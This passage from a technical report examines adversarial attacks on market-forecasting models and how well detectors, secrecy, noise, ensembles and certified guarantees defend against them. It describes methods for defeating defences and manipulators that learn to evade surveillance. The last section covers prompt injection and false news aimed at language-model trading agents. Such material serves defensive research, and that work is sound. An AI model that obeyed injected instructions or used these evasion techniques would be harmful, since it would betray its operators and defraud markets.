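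In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also answer "rejected". It is robust on a genuine input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the right answer or rejects. The new classifier handles an altered input z, at most e/2 from x, in these steps:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives an answer, that answer is right, because z is within e of x.
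2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because x itself is that close.
3. It gives the detector's answer for the input it found. That input is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from x, so the answer must be right.

The reverse conversion is also possible, so the two tasks are equally hard except for the factor of two and the computation required.

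When signals in the invented market are weak, with the 25 features averaging only +0.025 before a rise and −0.025 before a fall, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against shifts of 0.025 in either direction. By Tramèr's proof, no detector combined with a forecaster can then exceed 50% against shifts of up to 0.05, if wrongly rejecting a genuine input counts as an error. Subtracting 0.05 from each feature before a rise makes the data look exactly like genuine data before a fall, so a detector can't reject the altered inputs without also rejecting genuine ones.

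Tramèr also used the result to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known classifier. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had not been tested against an adaptive attacker, and other researchers later broke several of them.

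The search in step 2 of the proof is impractical for a neural network, so a fast detector might still be easier to build than a fast robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) also found detection and correct classification under attack to be equivalent for classification tasks, using its own definitions of both.

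The proof also requires the distance from x to z to equal the distance from z to x. An attacker can add orders but cannot delete other people's, so the proof does not cover a detector built only for attacks that add orders. False news has no obvious distance measure, and filters for it raise separate problems. The result concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector that stops careless attackers may still be worth having.

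### Manipulators who learn to evade surveillance

Unlike most trading firms, exchanges and regulators know which account placed each order, so they can look for manipulative traders instead of altered inputs. These traders can also adapt to avoid detection.

*Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) simulates this contest. The manipulator is a spoofer who buys shares, pushes the price up with large fake buy orders, and then sells. A neural network learned to rewrite these orders to resemble a market maker's, while changing them as little as possible. Wang and Wellman then retrained the detector on the rewritten orders and repeated the cycle. The table gives each version's effect on prices as a fraction of the original effect.

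| Strategy | Effect on prices | Average payoff | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | 1.00 | 411 | – | 100% |
| First adaptation | 0.50 | 362 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades, no fake orders | 0 | 324 | – | – |

Each adaptation almost completely evaded the existing detector but reduced the manipulator's profit. After the second, the manipulator earned less than a trader who made the same purchases and sales without fake orders. A detector that an attacker can evade may therefore still protect the market if evading it makes the attack unprofitable.

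A trained detector depends on being retrained with labelled examples of each new manipulation strategy. The simulator supplied thousands, but Wang and Wellman say that real order records identified as manipulation don't exist in any substantial quantity. They also note that a cleverer manipulator might keep more of the manipulation's effect. Another approach is to work out which fake order would be most profitable and look for orders like it. Fabre and Challet point out that this assumes spoofers place their orders optimally, which real ones may not.

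Nandi and colleagues ran a newer version of the contest, in which a program searched for ways to split and time fake orders. Fixed surveillance rules written by the researchers flagged none of the 2,400 test sessions that used the resulting strategies. A statistical detector trained on examples of similar strategies flagged all 2,400. The researchers caution that this result applies only to the family of strategies in the training data, and that a manipulator who traded differently could weaken the detector.

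Evading detection again reduced the gain in some conditions. The researchers first searched for strategies on smooth, simulated prices. On recorded Nasdaq prices, those developed without order limits triggered the fixed rules in more than half of the test periods. The researchers then repeated the search on recorded prices. In one setting, the new strategies triggered far fewer alerts but lost about 70% of the gain, while in another they kept nearly all of it.

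The statistical detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions from a large, legitimate market maker, but none of the 400 sessions from four other legitimate traders. If one in 1,000 sessions from accounts that trade like that market maker were manipulative, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for every real one.

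## Do hidden models, added noise or several models together stop an attack?

Each of these defences can make an attack harder to compute or require more resources, but none has reliably stopped an attacker who planned for it. Most leave the model's weakness in place and only make it harder to find. Most of the evidence comes from work on images, with a few small experiments on market models.

### Keeping the model secret

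A trading firm doesn't publish its price-prediction model, so an outsider can't calculate the model's gradients. This protection costs almost nothing, and most firms probably have it already. But an attacker may still be able to query the model or build a substitute for it.

An attacker can query a model by trial and error, submitting slightly different inputs to see how its scores, or only its answers, change. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). A lender with an online application form might answer that many, but a trading firm doesn't take queries, so the attacker would have to alter the market data repeatedly and guess from the firm's trades whether its forecast had changed.

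An attacker can train a substitute model without getting any answers from the firm's model. Researchers got past Proofpoint's commercial email protection by training their own version of its model and applying what they learned to the real one. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attack developed on one model can work on another partly because different models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries between their answers.

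### How well attacks transfer between market models

Nehemya and colleagues tested whether an attack transfers between three types of neural network, using IBM and Apple stock. They computed a fixed price change on one network and added it to the inputs of the other two, which then forecast "up" 93% to 95% of the time. Half of the forecasts would have been "up" without the change. If those all stayed "up", the change turned roughly 86% to 90% of the "down" forecasts into "up" forecasts.

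Hiding the type of network therefore gave almost no protection. But all three networks were trained on the same price history and used the same 17 features, and Nehemya and colleagues think the shared preprocessing code explains the result. The figure may not hold for a firm that builds its own features from different data. It is more worrying for inexperienced traders, who may end up with similar models because they have few open-source trading systems to choose from.

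Attacks transferred less well between the Ford models of Goldblum and colleagues. The first two rows of the table show how often a schedule of orders, computed in advance on one model, fooled each of the three models. The last row, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the share of correct forecasts that the direct attack overturned. That attack used each model's own gradients and had access to the whole minute of data.

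| Orders computed on | Linear model | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, in advance | 9.5% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| Feed-forward network, in advance | 11.9% | 36.1% | 40.5% |
| The model under attack, directly | 51.9% | 80.3% | 40.2% |

These models also shared their preprocessing, so shared code alone doesn't guarantee the very high rates seen in the other experiment. The attackers also had different powers, since one could change any price in the feed, while the other could only add whole shares to the order book.

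An attacker doesn't need to guess the target model's design correctly, since orders computed on the feed-forward network worked best against all three models. They worked slightly better against the linear model than orders computed on the linear model itself. An attacker who had to use the linear model as a substitute for the feed-forward network did worse against that network than one who had the network itself.

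### Attacking a trading program through its decisions

Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked hidden automated trading programs. Their attacker saw the programs' decisions but not their code, design, weights or training method.

The 139% loss of profit that Ataiefard and Hemmati report for a basic trading program is an average over single trading steps. Over a whole simulated day, the program lost 88% of its returns, so on average it still made a small profit. Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. They conclude that the attacker did most of its damage by changing the order book into states unfamiliar to the victim.

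Hiding the code didn't protect these programs, but the attacker had advantages that a real one would lack. It trained against each victim separately, in a simulator that contained that victim. Its reward also depended on how much the victim's action probabilities changed, and exchanges don't publish those probabilities. A real attacker would have to practise on a substitute or in the live market, where mistakes cost money.

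### Gradient masking

Some defences use gradient masking, which changes the model so that its gradients are useless even to an attacker who has a copy. The attacker can no longer use the gradients to find the direction towards an adversarial example, but the example still exists.

The toy price-prediction model forecasts "up" when its score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The input (0.3, 0.2) has a score of 0.4, but an allowed change to (0.15, 0.35) lowers the score to −0.05 and flips the forecast.

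Now multiply the score by 1,000. Every forecast stays the same, because positive scores stay positive and negative ones stay negative. But with the logistic loss, the slope that the attacker follows is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^score).

With a score of 400, the slope is smaller than 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. A standard gradient search then has no direction to follow, so it stops. The point (0.15, 0.35) still flips the forecast, and an attacker who divides the score by 1,000 finds it at once.

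Defensive distillation, a method from 2016, has much the same effect. The defender trains one network and uses its probabilities, in place of plain right answers, to train a second. Both networks calculate the probability of answer i from its score zᵢ as

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the answers. A large T makes the probabilities less extreme, which should teach the second network to respond more smoothly to small changes. After training, the defender sets T back to 1. The scores are then far too large for the formula, and the gradients almost vanish. As Tramèr and colleagues recount, dividing the scores by a large constant is enough to break the defence.

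The recurrent Ford network, an LSTM, probably masks its gradients by accident. It reads 6,000 averages in order, so a gradient has to pass back through thousands of steps and may vanish on the way. The direct attack overturned only half as many correct forecasts by this network as by the feed-forward one. Yet orders computed in advance on the feed-forward network, without any knowledge of the minute in question, fooled the recurrent network just as often as the direct attack.

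Goldblum and colleagues say only that these models "seemingly" mask their gradients. The two attacks aren't strictly comparable, because the advance orders made up about 0.8% of the shares in the book, while the successful direct ones made up less than 0.1%. The advance attack also had to produce a chosen answer, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. Still, a firm that tested its recurrent model only with the standard attack would probably overestimate its safety.

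*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs that a defence is obscuring the model's gradients. An attacker who knows less about the model does better than one who knows more, a single large step beats many small ones, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Another sign is that the attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the input without limit, since it should always succeed if the search is working.

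### Cleaning and rounding the input

A cleaning step is meant to remove the attacker's change before the input reaches the model. The defender can round the numbers, compress the data or replace unusual values with more typical ones. If g is the cleaning step and f is the model, the system's output for an input x is f(g(x)). Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same.

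*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a simple way around this. A good cleaning step changes genuine inputs very little, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the altered input through the real cleaning step and the model.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model at the cleaned input.
3. Apply that gradient to the uncleaned input, as if the cleaning step had done nothing.
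4. Repeat until the whole system gives a wrong answer.

Each step of the new attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. One group of defences cropped, compressed or rebuilt photographs, and the strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in its developers' tests. The attack, which also accounted for the random parts of these defences, reduced that to zero. Another defence used a generative model to make each image more like ordinary ones. Its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

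Cleaning can even make adversarial training less effective. One defence replaced each colour value with a row of yes-or-no entries, each showing whether the value exceeded a given threshold. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% robust accuracy. The attack lowered that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone, because the cleaning step had weakened the search for adversarial examples during training.

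Rounding would work poorly on prices. The attack on stocks priced at around $141 moved prices by an average of 3.6 cents. If the defender rounded every price to the nearest ten cents, and prices were spread evenly between the ten-cent marks, a rise of 3.6 cents would disappear 64% of the time and become ten cents the other 36%. The average shift would still be 3.6 cents, so a model that averages several prices, as the one attacked here did, would still pick up part of the attack. Rounding would also blur the small genuine moves that the forecast may depend on.

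### Adding random noise

If the defender changes each input at random before the model reads it, the attacker can't know exactly what the model will receive. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker's answer is to average over many draws:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ gradient of f(tᵢ(x)),

where each tᵢ is one random alteration. The attacker then follows the average, which leads to a change that works for most draws.

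One defence resized each image at random and added a border of random width. Its developers said that an attack over all the possible sizes and borders was computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced that accuracy to zero by averaging over the random sizes and borders, even though it counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

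Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with newer defences. One defence, with a reported robust accuracy of about 57%, mixed each image with randomly chosen others. Their attack lowered its accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same network reached without mixing. Another defence deleted random pixels and rebuilt the image from the rest. Averaging 40 gradients at each step of the attack cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%.

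Only one of the thirteen cases involved time-series data, like prices. It was a detector of attacks on speech recognition, which transcribed the beginning of a recording, up to a randomly chosen point, and compared the result with the transcript of the whole. The attack made the two transcripts agree every time, but needed a change about 12% larger than an attack on the undefended system.

For a price forecast, noise can cost more than it gains. Take the invented market with 25 independent features, where the best forecaster is right 67% of the time and an attacker makes it answer "up" 92% of the time by adding 0.31 to every feature. If the defender adds random noise as large as the market's own, the share of "up" answers under attack drops to 85%. But accuracy on unaltered data drops to 62%. The defender gives up almost a third of the forecaster's advantage over guessing to remove about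 a sixth of the attack's effect. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input would restore the accuracy, but in this example it would restore the attack as well. (Such votes have another use, as the basis of a mathematical guarantee.)

### Combining several models

A firm could train several models and follow the majority, hoping that an input which fools one will not fool the rest. This depends on how often each model fails and whether they fail together. If an attack fools each of three models with probability p, and they fail independently, it fools the majority with probability

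p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If an attack fools each of three models independently with probability p, the majority vote fails 2.8% of the time when p is 10% and 35% of the time when p is 40%. If each model answers "up" 94% of the time, as in the tests on IBM and Apple, the majority answers "up" 99% of the time, so voting makes the attack slightly more effective. If the models always fail together, voting doesn't help at any value of p. Combining models helps most when each one is already hard to fool, but attacks that transfer between models make independent failures unlikely.

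Tramèr and colleagues broke three such combinations of image networks. In the first, each network learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and their attack cut accuracy from a reported 57% to below 5%. Another combined three networks that stored numbers at different precisions and took a majority vote. Tramèr's team ran an ordinary gradient search on the average of the networks' probabilities, which cut the combination's accuracy to 1.5%.

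The remaining combination used extra training to make its networks disagree about the wrong answers. Its developers reported 48% accuracy under attack, but most of that apparent protection came from stopping the attack too early, after ten steps. Tripling the size of each step lowered accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Several further attempts, some with a different search method, reduced it to zero.

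Ataiefard and Hemmati tested a combination of three trading programs in a simulated market. The combined system followed whichever program was performing best. Under attack, it lost 74% of its returns over a day, compared with 88% for the single basic program. The attacker lost 26% of its own starting money attacking the combined system, up from 17% against the basic program. The industrial program, which had a similar structure with further refinements, lost 67% of its returns and cost the attacker 40% of its starting money.

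A firm can also use disagreement between models to decide when a person should review a case. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that combines several models and sends uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 pages that someone had altered to avoid detection, mostly with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. The figure doesn't include pages that fooled the detector completely, because those never reached the analysts. Human review is also too slow for a system that trades within a fraction of a second.

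### Testing against attackers who adapt

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no developers tested their defences against attacks designed for them in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Better testing didn't lead to defences that held up when other researchers tested them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

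Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they chose, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended model. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported every case they had selected in advance. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so a trading firm can't establish that its model is safe by running a standard set of attacks. It needs someone to study its particular defence and look for a way around it.

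*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports the same result for twelve defences of language models, most of which failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time.

Vassilev and colleagues reached a similar judgement in NIST's March 2025 report. They write that many proposed defences have failed against stronger attacks, and they name only three kinds that have remained effective: adversarial training, guarantees based on random noise, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. These three all reduce accuracy or require more computation, and the report's authors call designing models that are both robust and accurate "an open problem". They do not include secrecy, distillation, input cleaning or combinations of models among the effective defences.

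The 2018 and 2020 tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which an outsider targeting a trading firm would rarely have. They show that the defences fail against an attacker with that knowledge, but they didn't measure how much protection a firm gets from keeping its model secret.

### What secrecy and variety are worth

In the Ford experiment, an attacker who had the feed-forward network fooled it 36% of the time with orders computed in advance, and an attacker who had only the linear model fooled it 24% of the time. If each attempt were independent, the first attacker would need about three attempts per success and the second about four. More attempts mean more fees, more risk of unwanted trades and more chances for an exchange to notice, which may deter an attacker who expects a small profit.

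But the defender can't calculate in advance how effective this protection will be, because a better substitute model or a departing employee who takes the code can raise the attack's success rate at any time. Making the attack slower to compute also helps little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Even in a market where prices change every hundredth of a second, an attacker can spend days computing a universal perturbation beforehand.

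Combining models probably helps most when they use different data. When three networks used the same 17 features, an attacker had only one set of inputs to alter. If one model used prices and another used something the attacker couldn't alter, a change to the price feed could not affect both. But the second source would have to predict prices well enough to be worth using, and few do.

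## Can a mathematical guarantee cover a market attack?

A mathematical proof can guarantee that no attacker will change a forecast by altering a price feed within a small, stated limit. But for weak forecasts, the guarantee covers only very small alterations. Most guarantees also define the limit as a mathematical distance, whereas money and exchange rules limit someone who attacks by placing orders.

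### How randomized smoothing works

A majority vote over noisy copies of an input doesn't stop an attack by itself. It does let the defender calculate how large an attack would have to be to change the answer. This method is called randomized smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius it can guarantee. Their procedure is as follows:

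1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s.
2. Run the model on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
3. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer appears.
4. From the count, calculate a cautious estimate p of the answer's true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
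5. If p is one half or less, give no guarantee. Otherwise, calculate the certified radius.

For a model with two answers, the radius is

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If the attacker changes the input by d, and √(Σdᵢ²) is less than R, the most common answer stays the same. With three answers, as in the Ford models, the general formula also uses an upper limit q on the probability of the runner-up: R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

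The proof considers the worst possible model. A change of length L moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by L. Of all models that give the majority answer with probability p, the most vulnerable has a straight boundary between its answers, at right angles to the attacker's change. For that model, the probability of the majority answer falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/s),

which stays above one half as long as L is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals, so the method works for a network of any size.

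The radius is 2.33s when p is 0.99 but only 0.126s when p is 0.55. p measures how often the noisy copies agree, not how often the forecast is right. A price-prediction model that is nearly undecided will often have a low p. The radius shrinks further because p has to be estimated cautiously from a sample. If 55,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate is about 54.5% and the radius is 0.113s.

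### Why more noise may not help

For a given p, adding more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the copies disagree more, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained their networks on noisy images, because networks trained only on clean images usually handle noise badly. The table shows the best noise level they found for each radius.

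| Radius | Correct without attack | Correct and guaranteed | Noise level s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

For a model with a straight boundary, the two effects cancel exactly, so the radius doesn't depend on the noise level s. The toy price-prediction model forecasts "up" when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the input (0.3, 0.2) lies 0.179 from its boundary. About 96% of noisy copies give "up" when s is 0.1, and only 57% do when s is 1, but the radius is 0.179 in both cases. Smoothing doesn't change this model's forecasts, so it only measures how robust each one already was.

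That measurement can still be useful. In the invented market with 25 weak features, an attacker who adds 0.31 to every feature makes a change of length 0.31 × √25 = 1.55. If a firm trades only when the radius is at least 1.55, this attack cannot have flipped the direction of any trade it makes.

However, on an ordinary day only 16% of forecasts have a radius that large, so the firm would skip the rest. This is partly offset by better accuracy, since 85% of the forecasts it kept would be right, instead of the usual 67%. Under attack, the firm would still make "up" trades, but only 67% of them would be right, because the attack also makes weak "up" forecasts look strong. The firm would almost never act on a "down" forecast, so the attacker could still prevent half of the firm's trades, though it couldn't reverse them.

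Speed is another limit. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a simple vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. A small price model runs much faster, but 100,000 runs would be hard to finish in the hundredth of a second between snapshots. A firm could instead certify recorded inputs overnight to measure how robust the model usually is, but this would not guarantee any live forecast. With fewer copies, the vote is more often too close to call, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause such close votes.

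### Tracking ranges through the network

The main alternative is bound propagation, which needs no random samples. It works through the network one layer at a time, calculating the lowest and highest value each number could take under any allowed change. If an attacker may change each feature of the toy input by 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score then lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so the forecast is certain to stay "up". If the attacker may change each feature by 0.15, the score could be as low as −0.05, so there is no guarantee.

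In a deep network, these ranges tend to become too wide because the method often allows combinations of values that could never occur together. It may then fail to certify a forecast that no attacker could change. Exact methods avoid this but need far more computation. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. The feed-forward Ford network has about 32,000 neurons, so size alone might not rule out an exact check.

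### Guarantees for forecasts

*Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) argued that financial models should come with robustness guarantees, but tests of certified forecasts on market data are still rare. One of the closest, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022), included exchange rates among its four datasets. It used DeepAR, a network that assigns probabilities to a range of possible future values.

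A guarantee for such a forecast can't promise that nothing will change, because any alteration moves the numbers a little. It limits how far they move. Yoon and colleagues measure the shift as the average difference between the old and new quantiles, which are the values that the forecast puts at each level of probability. If the smoothed forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation v, their formula for small attacks simplifies to

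shift ≤ (v / s) × L.

A small shift can reverse a trade. Suppose a model forecasts that a currency will rise by 0.1%, with v at 2% and s at 50% of the exchange rate. The guarantee no longer rules out a reversal once L reaches 0.025, equivalent to changing each of 120 daily rates by about 0.23%.

The table shows the average error for the last day of a 30-day exchange-rate forecast, as a percentage of the actual rate. An attack of size 0.4 could change each of 120 daily rates by about 3.7%.

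| Size of attack | Original network | Smoothed | Trained on noisy data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 9.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| 1.4 | 24.3% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on noisy data, which carries no guarantee by itself. Smoothing alone helped only slightly and made the forecasts worse when there was no attack. The attacks were also very large by market standards. By comparison, the fixed change of 0.02% that fooled the stock models would have a size of about 0.001 when applied to 25 prices. Yoon and colleagues don't report how large their guarantees were on any dataset, or how often the forecasts got the direction right.

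A second experiment altered only the newest value, which makes it closer to a live attack. Doubling that value moved the original network's exchange-rate forecasts by 15.0%. Smoothing reduced this to 10.1%, and training on noisy data reduced it to 3.6%. But when the newest value was genuine, the smoothed forecasts moved by 2.4%, compared with 0.3% for the original network. Smoothing would therefore give a trader some protection during an attack, but also larger forecast revisions every day.

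An attacker may not need to touch the target price at all. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, describe someone who trades in other stock indices to mislead a model that uses them to forecast a particular stock. Their guarantee limits how much an attack can change the probability of any forecast range:

change in probability ≤ √m × L / s,

where m is the number of series. With ten series, the limit reaches 100% when L is about 0.32s, and beyond that it guarantees nothing.

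The tests used data on road traffic and electricity use, not stocks. When the attacker could alter all the other traffic series, the forecasting loss was 0.41 with no defence, 0.34 with smoothing and 0.19 with a form of adversarial training that has no guarantee. On the electricity data, when the attacker could alter seven series, smoothing made no real difference, and the adversarial training again worked better.

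Work from 2026 improves the mathematics of guarantees more than the evidence about markets. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) gets stronger guarantees for numerical predictions by also using the smoothed model's variance and gradient. Its experiments use artificial data, rotated digits and photographs of faces. *GeoCert* (2026) builds certification into the forecasting model itself. With 20% random noise, the model's average squared error was 0.168, compared with 0.189 and 0.196 for two standard models. However, random noise is a much easier test than an attack.

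*RobustFTS*, which is designed for trading models, adds noise in proportion to recent price volatility and combines this with adversarial training on realistic price changes. The share of predictions that withstood attack rose from 12.4% to 73.2%, while the error on unaltered data grew by only 2%. The improvement was measured against three families of attack and is not a guarantee, and the paper says that adaptive attacks need further study.

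### The same distance at different prices

A certified radius is a poor measure of how much money an attack would cost. In the simplified Ford order book, an order to sell 5,000 shares at $9.01 raises the weighted average by 0.4 cents. If the order stays for the whole minute, it changes all 6,000 averages, and the length of the change is $0.004 × √6,000, or about 31 cents. If it stays for one second, the length is 4 cents. The order ties up about $45,000 in both cases. In a book a tenth as deep, a $4,500 order would have the same effect.

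No single radius therefore corresponds to a fixed amount of capital. A radius large enough to cover every attack that capital could fund would also cover many attacks that no trader could carry out, such as changing past prices. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider one measure of distance too crude for time series, and limit both the number of altered points and the size of each change.

Standard guarantees also assume that a change to one input doesn't affect the predictions for others, as *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) explains. With a sliding window of 25 one-minute prices, one false price can enter 25 forecasts. A guarantee for a single forecast doesn't limit how many of them an attacker could spoil in a day.

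The guarantee fits a corrupted price feed better, because there the attacker's main limit is the size of the change. Adding 3.6 cents to each of 25 prices gives a total change of length 18 cents. To cover that with p at 0.99, the defender needs noise of about 8 cents per price, roughly twice the change to each price. With p at 0.55, the defender needs $1.43 per price.

### A stable forecast can still be wrong

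A model that always answers "up" has an unlimited certified radius but is useless. To exclude such models, image researchers usually count only answers that are both guaranteed and correct, but this requires the right answer, which a trader doesn't know yet. *TrajRS* (2026), which certifies forecasts of where pedestrians will walk, guarantees that the error stays below a safety threshold. That is closer to what a trader wants, but the calculation uses the path the pedestrian actually took, so it can only check forecasts afterwards.

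When the attacker places real orders, the correct forecast may change too. A guarantee that the Ford forecast will stay at "no significant change" would be harmful if the attacker's sell order pushed the price down.

The noise needed for a guarantee can also hide genuine signals. To cover the 31-cent change to the Ford averages with p at 0.99, the defender would have to add about 13 cents of noise to each average, though the stock moves in one-cent steps. The noise mostly cancels over a full minute, but the average of 100 snapshots within one second would still be off by about 1.3 cents, enough to hide most brief movements. For exchange rates, Yoon and colleagues used noise equal to half of each rate. The forecasts still worked, perhaps because predicting a currency's approximate level is much easier than predicting which way it will move.

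Some trading rules are meant to react to tiny changes. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes a price sequence that counts as an upward trend, although any change to the last price, however small, could cancel the signal. The method does not certify that sequence. This is correct, but it leaves the trader without protection when the price is close to the threshold.

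### Writing the guarantee in shares and dollars

These problems don't rule out guarantees for markets, because the budget doesn't have to be an ordinary distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that smoothing can use other kinds of noise and other measures of change. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses a distance that allows for stretching and shifting in time. Anand and Pappas (2026) calculate the largest error an attacker can cause without exceeding a detection limit in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. A budget based on a detection limit might suit an attacker who has to get past a firm's data checks.

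For an order book, the defender could add random orders instead of random changes to the averages. Suppose each noisy copy gets between zero and N extra shares at every price level, with all numbers equally likely, and the orders stay for the full minute. If the attacker adds k shares in total, the probability of any answer changes by at most about k/N. The forecast is therefore safe if

k < (p − ½) × N.

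Multiplying both sides by the lowest price turns this into a limit in dollars. At $9 a share, $100,000 buys about 11,100 shares. With p at 0.99, N would have to be about 22,700 shares at every price level, and with p at 0.55, about 222,000. The simplified Ford book holds only 10,000 shares in total, so the forecast would have to work despite noise much larger than the real orders. An attacker can also cancel an order and reuse the money a second later. Under this simple formula, covering sixty orders in a minute would take sixty times as much noise, although better mathematics could probably reduce that.

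Bound propagation handles cancelled orders more easily. If the attacker can have at most 5,000 extra shares in the simplified book at any moment, the weighted average must lie between about $8.995 and $9.002, whatever the attacker did a second earlier. The defender could calculate such a range for each of the 6,000 averages and pass the ranges through the network to get a valid guarantee based on the attacker's capital. This method would probably certify few forecasts, because the ranges include rapid swings that a real attacker couldn't produce, and because a model this close to guessing has little margin.

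Both calculations count only the attacker's own orders. If a large sell order makes other traders cancel their bids, those cancellations also change the model's input, and they cost the attacker nothing. A complete guarantee would need an upper limit on how strongly other traders can react, but existing models of the order book only estimate the likely reaction.

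## Do defences work for systems that trade on news?

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army sent a false Associated Press tweet that wiped an estimated $136 billion off the S&P 500. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says the fall took 60 seconds, while Wang and Saxena report three minutes.

The hackers needed a trusted account to do this. A language model that trades on news may also act on a post from an unknown account, without anyone reading it first. In 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on its own, to their brokerage accounts. Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Existing defences can stop many attacks that hide instructions in the news, but they are much less reliable against a false report that reads like a true one.

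### One changed word in a tweet

Xie and colleagues attacked three neural networks that use tweets and recent prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets, but can quote a real tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym, and the network receives this copy along with the original. In one example, the copy of a tweet about the mining company BHP said details would be "exercised in" instead of "filled in" on Tuesday, and the forecast changed from "up" to "down".

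The attacker used gradients to choose the tweet and the word, which requires a copy of the network. The attack overturned 12% to 20% of correct forecasts, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. In a trading simulation of about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 lost about $2,500 without an attack and $3,200 more than that under attack. Because the investor lost money even without an attack, the simulation is weak evidence of what would happen to a profitable system.

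These altered tweets are typical adversarial examples. They mean almost the same as the originals, so the network's output should not have changed. A false report, however, makes a new claim, and a system that treats the claim as true would reasonably change its decision.

### False reports and hidden instructions

A trading system built on a language model reads market data and news, and gets its rules from a prompt. These might include following trends and holding one position at a time. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the news for the model to ignore its rules. This works only if the model abandons its task. A false report can work even if the model does its task correctly, because a system built to sell when a company is in serious trouble will sell when it reads a false report of such trouble.

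Wang and Saxena compared the two approaches in a study of about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. They tested a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. False information succeeded 62% of the time and instruction-like text 14%. The rate for instruction-like text rises to 16% if we exclude instructions to misuse software tools that the system didn't have.

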